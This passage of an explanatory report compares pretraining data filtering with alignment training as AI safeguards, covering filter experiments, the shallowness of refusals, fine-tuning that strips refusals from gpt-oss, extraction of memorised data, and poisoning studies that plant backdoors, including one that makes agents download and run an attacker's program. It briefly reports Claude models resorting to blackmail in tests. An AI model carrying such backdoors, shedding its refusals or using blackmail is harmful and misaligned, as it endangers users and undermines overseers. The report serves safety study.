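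The proposals fit some subjects better than others. Relatively few people need to know how to work with dangerous pathogens, so a biology filter might inconvenience only a small group that the company could register. But security knowledge is useful to anyone who maintains software, so the trusted group could soon include a large share of the world's programmers.

The restricted database in EleutherAI's version also protects little if the public model can find the same papers through an ordinary web search. The company would have to filter search results as well, or train the model not to use them. Anthropic tried filtering the material its models could reach through tools and found that this didn't give enough assurance against misuse.

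### Harms that neither team covers

The best argument against the division is that a harm can enter a model at a point that neither team checks. For example, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found cyber-related content and vulnerability-research tasks in its midtraining data and its RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward.

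This can happen unintentionally. A developer who wants a better programmer collects difficult programming tasks, and some of those involve finding security holes. A filter on the pretraining data would have missed this material because it came in later. Refusal training would have left the skill in place, and the RL tasks would have kept strengthening it. Moonshot had to remove the material from both the pretraining data and the RL tasks, so it did part of its data mitigation during post-training.

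Reflection AI's Beam has a different gap. Its safety SFT covers every area of harm in the company's policy, but none of its reported data filters covers weapons knowledge. Even if the data and alignment teams had each covered everything on their own lists, that knowledge would still be in the weights, and anyone who downloads the model can train away its refusals.

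## How well does data filtering work on its own?

Since August 2025, several research groups have trained pairs of models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered. Most of these models were far smaller than Beam. In most of the comparisons, filtering reduced the target ability with little loss in other abilities. The drop ranged from a third of the above-chance score on one test to nearly all of it on another.

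### From a definition to a retrained model

Building a filter starts with deciding what to remove. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, they counted virology, human physiology and diagnosis as medical, but not epidemiology, psychology or non-medical genetics. This definition limits how well a classifier can work, because text that falls outside it stays in the training data even if it could help a model learn the unwanted subject.

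The developer then needs labelled examples. A strong language model usually labels a sample of documents, 128,000 in this case. A smaller classifier learns from the sample to score new text, and it has to use little enough compute to run over the whole collection.

Since the classifier produces a score, the developer also has to choose a threshold above which text is removed. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of caught documents that really are harmful. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, where P is precision and R is recall:

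$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An F1 near 1 requires both to be high.

The developer removes everything above the threshold and pretrains a new model from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made their filter about ten times less effective. The developer then trains an otherwise identical model on the same amount of unfiltered text and gives both models the same tests.

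### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered pretraining data to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They compared five kinds of classifier.

| Classifier | What makes it flag a document | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional | It resembles the harmful examples used in training | A small language model |
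| Prompted constitutional (two versions) | It breaks written rules given in the prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model |
| Holdout loss (two versions) | A model specialised in CBRN text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | It contains words and word pairs typical of harmful text | A very cheap word-based classifier |
| Named entities | It is dense with names from a list of sensitive terms | Plain text search |

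The researchers had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. A version of Sonnet that doesn't refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The prompted classifier did best on these documents, with an F1 of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94.

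Running Sonnet over the entire pretraining collection would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried combining this classifier with the prompted one as a second step, or with the list of names.

Adding the best-scoring classifier made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter did slightly better on CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. For example, a web page might have one useful paragraph in the middle of a history of the Cold War, while every synthetic document directly answered a question. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, and that a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions its developers would struggle to write down. The experiment doesn't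 show which explanation is right.

The list of names gave no consistent improvement either, so they used the fine-tuned classifier alone. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both twins trained on the same number of examples. On WMDP, where guessing gets 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. The share of the above-chance score that filtering removed was

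$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

Each accuracy has a stated margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are taken at face value, the share lost is roughly 28% to 39%. The filtered model showed no significant drop in prose, code, mathematics or general exam questions. It also maintained its performance on harmless chemistry and biology, where an overly aggressive filter had reduced performance the most.

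This is good evidence that a filter can separate some hazardous knowledge from ordinary science. It's weaker evidence about how much a filter would achieve in a commercial model. The unfiltered comparison model scored not much better than guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove, whereas Grok 4 Fast answered 85.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Chen and colleagues also tried several thresholds before choosing the one behind the headline result, which may make the filter look slightly better than it is.

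### Rare text and false alarms

Harmful documents are rare, so a classifier's test score is misleading even when the test documents are realistic. Suppose 0.1% of a billion documents are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 950,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Kept | 50,000 | 989,010,000 |
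| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 |

About 11 of every 12 documents the filter removes are harmless, so its precision is under 9%. Its F1 on this collection is 0.16, but it would be 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents.

Losing 1% of a collection to false alarms matters because the losses are concentrated in subjects such as virology and vaccines, where harmless documents look most like weapons research. A random loss of the same size would hardly matter. If the developer raised the threshold, and that cut false alarms to 0.1% and recall to 80%, the filter would remove only about a million harmless documents, but it would leave 200,000 harmful ones instead of 50,000.

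Real filters face the same trade-off. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that the hazardous-biology classifier from O'Brien and colleagues has a precision of only 44% at 98% recall, and that using it removed over 8% of the training data.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Some of this waste comes from removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of the educational web pages they used for training as medical, but only half the tokens in those pages were medical. Also, only about 23% of all the pages had no medical tokens. Removing documents therefore loses a lot of harmless text and still leaves many medical passages in place.

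Token-level filtering removes only the medical words and phrases. One version, loss masking, changes the training formula by multiplying each token's term by a switch, m_t, which is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The medical words stay in the input as context for the rest of the page, but training doesn't teach the model to predict them. A stricter version, removal, also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

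Labelling individual tokens is harder than labelling documents. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features that each tend to respond to a particular subject. They found 600 features related to medicine in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded strongly to it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with a weaker response, so that it covered an entire phrase about inserting a catheter and not just the word "catheter". Running this process on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to imitate it.

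Token filtering and document filtering were each tested at many thresholds on models with 521 million weights. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, token filtering reduced biology ability only slightly.

In the paper's most striking result, the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

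That comparison probably exaggerates the practical difference between the methods, because loss masking acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens, which the comparison also measures. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the models on two sets of medical exam questions. Document and token filtering both brought scores close to chance, though the token-filtered models scored somewhat lower.

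The gap was clearer on open-ended questions. A judge model rated answers correct at least ten times less often for the token-filtered models than for the unfiltered one, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model gave contaminated food as the cause, while the model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media. Document filtering could also lead to strange errors. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the document-filtered model described a cold as something that happens below 4°C.

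### Larger models

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford increased the size of their models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The filtered models continued to improve at medicine, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They removed specialised text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, but kept specialised text on virology. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on everything else.

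Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve at specialised text mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from almost any document. A larger model gets more of its improvement from the specialised material itself, so it loses more when that material is missing. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

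The trend also appears in protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence much as ordinary language models predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They could identify the viral proteins from a scientific database, so they didn't have to train a classifier.

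One test compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both.

The filter affected some viral families much more than others. At the largest model size, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three quarters of the drop in performance at predicting viral sequences. On the mutation test, the score for the influenza family fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered models performed best on retroviruses, and filtering tended to reduce performance more on families that a model handled well without it. A developer worried mainly about influenza would have gained almost nothing from this filter, even though its average effect looks substantial.

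The lost ability was also cheap to restore. Someone with the missing sequences could fine-tune the largest model to match its unfiltered version for $47 to $79 in computing time.

Filtering may still become less effective in much larger models, because they could learn more from the few harmful documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether such models need increasingly extensive filtering. Shilov and colleagues think filtering for these models will need more accurate classifiers. They cite research on data poisoning, in which attackers plant documents in training data to change a model's behaviour. In that research, the number of documents required stayed roughly constant as models and their training data grew.

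The comparison with poisoning may be too pessimistic, since attackers design their documents to have a large effect, while most documents that a filter misses are ordinary. Rathi and Radford's best classifier had an error rate of 11%, and filtering with it still became more effective as models got larger. But Beam has about a hundred times as many weights as the largest model that Roland and colleagues trained, so the trend could reverse between those two sizes.

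### How much label errors matter

Rathi and Radford simulated worse classifiers by randomly flipping some of the labels from their best one. A small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and further errors did progressively less additional damage. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through.

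Roland and colleagues tested a more extreme case in which only half of the training data had labels. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so about half of the text on the target subjects stayed in. The filtered model predicted those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, which is a much smaller effect than a developer might expect from removing half of the harmful text.

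A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. Rathi and Radford found that this works better in larger models, because larger models can learn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. It still reduced performance in all areas. Shilov and colleagues found more localised damage when they tried to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology made the model worse at biology than removing biology articles alone, but also worse at those neighbouring subjects.

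Roland et al. and Shilov et al. also tested an alternative to deleting harmful text. They trained the model on it but directed much or all of what the model learned from it into a separate part of the network, then switched that part off. This approach tolerates missing labels better than filtering does, because once the separate part has learned a subject from labelled examples, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly updates that part too.

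With half the labels missing, the version from Roland and colleagues reduced the 85% figure to 60%. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they switched off the separate part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens.

In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as RLHF, would strengthen or weaken the separation. They still regard filtering as the gold standard for removing an ability when the labels are accurate and complete.

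### The dispute over gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered CBRN material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b, yet the model did about as well on many biology tests as the company's other models of similar general ability. OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

One safety researcher outside the company had expected a good filter to remove enough virology text to lower that score greatly. He saw no sign of a large drop and guessed that the filter did very little, though he thought there was about a 40% chance that it had a large effect.

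OpenAI's own comparison partly supports his doubt. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filter for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, after training both not to refuse. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict.

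Wallace and colleagues conclude that halving the data had no substantial effect. They suggest this may have an upside, because an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

This comparison is much better evidence about the halving than about the CBRN filter. OpenAI had the filter before it made o4-mini, so it may have used the filter for both models, in which case comparing them couldn't show the filter's effect. The two models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. The halving result is what we would expect from the experiment by Roland and colleagues, since a model trained on half of the text on a subject can still learn most of what it would have learned from all of it.

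A reader replied to the safety researcher that gpt-oss was less capable than its scores suggested, noting that it scored below o4-mini on less familiar and private tests. The researcher agreed this was plausible, as he had looked only at the published benchmarks. But inflated scores could hide the filter's effect only if OpenAI's training had inflated them more in biology than in other subjects.

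Another reader objected that OpenAI had published too little about the filter for outsiders to draw strong conclusions. OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt by training two small models, one with the CBRN filter and one without, as Anthropic did with its own filter, and publishing the difference.

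## What does alignment training change, and what does it leave in the model?

Anything a data filter misses can still shape the weights, so alignment training has to deal with its effects. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning (RL) shows why that training can make a harmful response rare without making it impossible.

### How RL changes the odds

A developer wants the model to earn high rewards, but not to change so much that it loses its fluency or learns to exploit flaws in the scoring. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

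$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a whole response and r(x,y) is its reward. π_θ is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before RL. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and is zero only when they match. β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

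For any prompt, one set of probabilities maximises this objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of all those products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best solution because the objective equals β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π_θ‖π\*). Training can't change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the model matches π\*.

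Suppose β is 1 and the model can give either a harmless response, with a reward of 0, or a harmful one, with a reward of −5. The formula then multiplies the harmful response's probability by exp(−5), or about 0.0067.

| | Harmful response starts at 0.30 | Harmful response starts at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, after multiplying | 0.00202 | 0.000202 |
| Harmless, after multiplying | 0.70 | 0.97 |
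| Harmful, after dividing by the sum | 0.29% | 0.02% |
| Expected harmful responses in 10,000 | 29 | 2 |

In both cases, training divides the odds of a harmful response by about 148. A model that was more likely to give the harmful response before RL is still more likely to afterwards. Someone who asks 1,000 times has a 94% chance of getting at least one harmful response from the first model, and a 19% chance from the second.

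Halving β would reduce the probability from 0.29% to about 0.002%, but it would also weaken the penalty against every other kind of drift. With any finite reward and positive β, the probability stays above zero.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the simpler method used for Olmo 3, relies on the same starting model. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give its loss for a refusal y_r and a harmful response y_h:

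$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\right]\right)\right]$$

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the odds of the refusal over the harmful response rise from their starting value. Training can therefore lower the loss without eliminating the harmful response.

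The formula is an idealisation because it assumes the model has reached the best possible solution for every prompt, whereas real training covers a limited set of prompts and stops early. A jailbreak unlike anything in that set may leave the old odds almost unchanged. RL also learns from responses that the model produces during training, so a response too rare to come up gets no direct penalty. Training may also remove more than the formula suggests, since changing the weights can damage an ability as a side effect. The formula can't show this because it describes only the probabilities of responses.

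*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that reinforcement learning (RL) changes how much a model uses its existing abilities but doesn't create new ones, so safety training suppresses harmful abilities without eliminating them. The paper extends this conclusion to safety from studies of RL for reasoning. The extension is plausible, but removing a model's refusals and testing which abilities remain provides stronger evidence.

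### gpt-oss without its refusals

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company made a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They compared the modified models with OpenAI's o3 and three open-weight models.

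Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while general benchmark scores held up. So the extensive safety training had left most of the model's general ability available to someone who removed the refusals.

In biology, the clearest change was on a test of long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored 0 because it refused every question, so its score clearly didn't measure what it could do. The biology version exceeded the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute its gains partly to the loss of refusals and partly to new ability, so the test doesn't show exactly how much ability the refusals had hidden in the released model.

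The biology version was weaker at finding errors in laboratory protocols, where it remained below the expert baseline even after targeted training. It scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Training for cybersecurity achieved much less. The tuned model improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. Every model failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused on these tests, so training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools.

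OpenAI's "High" threshold marks the level of capability that would raise serious concern. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after the adversarial training. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the tuned model. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

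Wallace and colleagues strengthened only their own model, which made the comparison with other open models cautious in one respect. If they had tuned the others too, gpt-oss would probably have added less to what was already available. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the researchers didn't try restoring the documents that the company's data filter had removed. They acknowledge that further pretraining on those documents might have increased the model's abilities.

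They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. Each company could truthfully report that its release was only slightly more capable than the last, even as the releases together took open models to a dangerous level. This concern applies to Reflection's argument for releasing Beam.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

OpenAI was able to remove refusals without ruining the rest of the model, possibly because safety training changes only a small part of each response.

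In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B before any alignment training, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. When they made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The same opening lowered the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so alignment training could make them look safe just by teaching them to start one.

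To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the token probabilities of each aligned model with those of its base model. The difference at position k is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the next token:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once the beginning of a harmful answer was written, the aligned models' chance of continuing it rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

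Part of the reason is the training data, because people who write example refusals seldom start with harmful instructions and then switch to refusing. In RL, a model that always opens with an apology hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely rewarded for recovering from one.

Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical reason why training concentrates on the opening of a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the direct push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If "I" has a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a refusal, the push is 0.95, but if a later word has a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is already under way, the push is only 0.01.

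This probably explains only part of the effect. Their proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain and covers only the start of training. In the two Llama base models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they describe values around 0.5 as high for ordinary language. At 0.5, the push is still half its maximum, so the model would still learn later tokens, but more slowly.

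Newer work suggests that models can detect harm well past the opening of an answer, even when they don't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally introduce an assistant's turn into partly written answers, then examined the model's internal activity at those markers. This activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the words of the answer itself, which may be why it did so little to stop the model.

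Developers can also train for deeper refusals. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that start harmfully and then return to a refusal, which made the models more robust to several attacks. Reflection's training examples, which teach Beam to recover after harmful text earlier in a conversation, have a similar purpose. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced preference training in stages and measured how strongly it suppressed each token of an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression was 2.7 times as strong as with standard DPO. The models also better resisted attacks on the opening of the response.

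Two other methods use the model's reasoning. In *SAVeR²* (2026), the aligned model differed greatly from the base model on safety prompts, throughout its reasoning and answer, but only slightly on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety alignment as shallow. Its method has the model assess a request before deciding how to respond, and most of the change from training occurs during that assessment.

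These results show that shallow refusals result from how developers train models and can be reduced. But a large distance from the base model doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the change in probabilities may not survive an attack on the weights. Circuit breaking tries to reach deeper than the opening words of a response by disrupting the model's internal processing of harmful content.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

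Qi and colleagues cite earlier findings that, even without an attacker, training an aligned model on harmless data can make it less safe. They suggest that shallow alignment is part of the cause. In their own experiment, which used harmful examples, the model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer changed the most. Six training steps raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

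In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned newer models on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench benchmark rose from 3.5% to 18.5% after training on Alpaca and to 51% after Dolly. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 6% to 11% after Alpaca and to 36% after Dolly.

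The effect varied with the test as well as the data. On a second set of harmful requests, Llama 3 8B became slightly safer after training on Alpaca, with the share of requests that succeeded falling from 8.6% to 6.6%, but much less safe after training on Dolly. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service therefore can't assume that the model will still refuse harmful requests, or that one safety benchmark will detect the problem if it doesn't.

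Data mitigation can also help preserve a model's safety training during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues built a filter that compares the model's internal representations of training examples with those of safe refusals and unsafe answers, then removes the examples most likely to weaken safety. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on programming data, filtering reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 14.5% to 10.25%, with almost no change in the model's programming score. The removed examples may not look harmful to a person, so an ordinary toxicity filter could miss them.

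There is also evidence that alignment can survive further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and they generally stayed as aligned or misaligned as they had been after post-training. The test measured how misaligned the models were, not whether they refused harmful requests, so it doesn't contradict the results on refusals. But it suggests that some effects of training last longer than others.

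### Memorised text

Alignment training can also hide that a model has memorised its training data. In late 2023, a team led by researchers at Google DeepMind got ChatGPT to print passages of its training text word for word, including personal contact details. It rarely did this in ordinary use. Alignment training had made it respond like an assistant but hadn't removed the passages from its weights.

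A test that only checks a chatbot's ordinary answers would therefore underestimate how much the model has memorised. So developers have good reason to delete repeated copies before pretraining, even if the finished chatbot almost never recites anything.

### Poisoned pretraining data

Researchers can study this problem more precisely by planting text in the training data than by looking at passages the model memorised by accident, because they know exactly what they added and can check for its effects after each stage of training. Attackers who poison training data often want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

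Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied SFT and DPO using clean data. Three of their four attacks survived:

- One made the model write gibberish when it saw the trigger.
- Another made it repeat private text from its prompt.
- A third needed no trigger and biased its comparisons of products or facts.

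The fourth attack was meant to make the model obey harmful requests when the trigger appeared, but safety training overwrote it. The safety classifier rated the poisoned models no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues caution that their models may have been too weak to learn this more complicated behaviour in the first place. The gibberish attack survived safety training even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

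Percentages can make poisoning look harder than it is, because 0.1% of a very large collection is an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore counted documents instead. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, with proportionally more clean data for the larger ones. At every size, 250 poisoned documents created a gibberish backdoor, but 100 did not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

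In that experiment, Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor straight after pretraining and didn't test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, they gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained the model to answer German questions in English. The backdoor almost disappeared. This was an easy case for alignment training because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

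The most worrying results are from agents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents using clean SFT, DPO and RL. They tested two triggers: an ordinary-looking file path that might appear in a user's request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command after all three training stages.

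| Model size | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining, because the base model hadn't yet learned the agent's conversation format. SFT taught the model this format, and the backdoor emerged. DPO made almost no difference, and RL reduced it only slightly in some cases. The models almost never produced the command on prompts without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on capability tests, so the usual checks would have given a developer little reason to suspect a backdoor.

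Planted documents that described the harmful association in ordinary prose worked much better than examples of an agent carrying it out. With the file-path trigger and the largest model, the success rates were 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns something like a fact from prose, whereas later training can overwrite the response it learns from an example. Clean post-training then trains the agent to use tools without correcting the false fact.

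The attack was much weaker with less poisoned data. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Nobody has tested these attacks on a model of commercial size. Hu and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues as having shown that poisoning survives SFT and DPO, but the earlier paper does not settle whether it does.

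Across these experiments, alignment training worked best when its examples opposed the planted behaviour. In situations the examples don't cover, the model can fall back on the behaviour it learned in pretraining. A developer can't write examples against a backdoor it doesn't know about, so it has to keep poisoned documents out of the data or stop the resulting action. Filtering is difficult too, because a simple attack may succeed if the filter misses a few hundred of those documents.

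### What filtering cannot do

Unlike data filtering, alignment training can teach a model to treat the same knowledge differently in different conversations, because the reward r(x,y) depends on the prompt x as well as the response y. For example, a developer can reward the model for telling a nurse how much of a drug is fatal and penalise it for telling someone who has just threatened a relative.

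Alignment training can also cover harmful text that the user supplies. For example, a model can learn to decline when someone pastes in a dangerous laboratory protocol and asks it to find the mistake. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to resist prompt injections.

Alignment training can reward agents for asking permission and penalise them for acting without it. It can also address goals that an agent pursues against its users' wishes, as Claude models did when they resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests.

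But the training has to include actions. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the safety examples came from conversations, while the RL tasks rewarded the agent for using a command line correctly. Their result is therefore weak evidence against training that penalises dangerous commands, such as the tool-use tasks that Reflection gave Beam's alignment teacher. Hu and colleagues favour checking an agent's commands before they run, because that can stop a harmful action whatever triggered it.

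## Do the two layers reduce harm independently or together?

Using both a data filter and alignment training makes harm much rarer than either does alone if they fail for unrelated reasons, but the extra layer adds little if the same attack defeats both. The most direct evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who attacked models that had a filter, a post-training safeguard, or both. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents.

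### The arithmetic of two layers

Harm requires both layers to fail. The filter fails, with probability p, if the model can still draw on dangerous knowledge. Alignment training fails, with probability q, if the model uses that knowledge to help with a harmful request. If the two failures are independent, the probability of harm is pq. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, that is 0.02, or 20 successful attempts at harm in 1,000.

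If the failures tend to happen together, the probability is higher:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated. With ρ = 0.5, the probability that both layers fail is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08. Alignment training alone would let through 0.1 of the attacks, so the filter stops only one in five of those that get past alignment training, compared with four in five if the failures were unrelated.

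Differences in attackers' skill can produce a correlation that high without any subtle link between the layers. Suppose one attacker in 13 is skilled enough to always defeat both layers, and the layers fail independently against the other 12. With the same overall p and q, the correlation is exactly 0.5, and the skilled attackers account for about 77 of the 80 successes in 1,000 attempts.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but a tenth of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many share ways of failing. They didn't assess data filtering, but they argue that a technique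 is more valuable when it fails in different conditions from the others, which would favour filtering if its failures do differ.

The developer's definition of harm is a likely source of shared failures. If the same list of dangerous topics guides both the data filter and the refusal examples, neither will cover a topic missing from the list.

Attackers can also change p, the chance that the model has the dangerous knowledge, and q, the chance that it fails to refuse. Removing the model's refusals raises q to 1 and the risk from 0.02 to 0.2, while pasting the missing knowledge into the prompt raises p to 1 and the risk from 0.02 to 0.1. An attacker who does both faces neither safeguard. Against a determined attacker, the effort needed to defeat each layer is therefore a more useful measure than the product of the probabilities.

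### Building the filtered models

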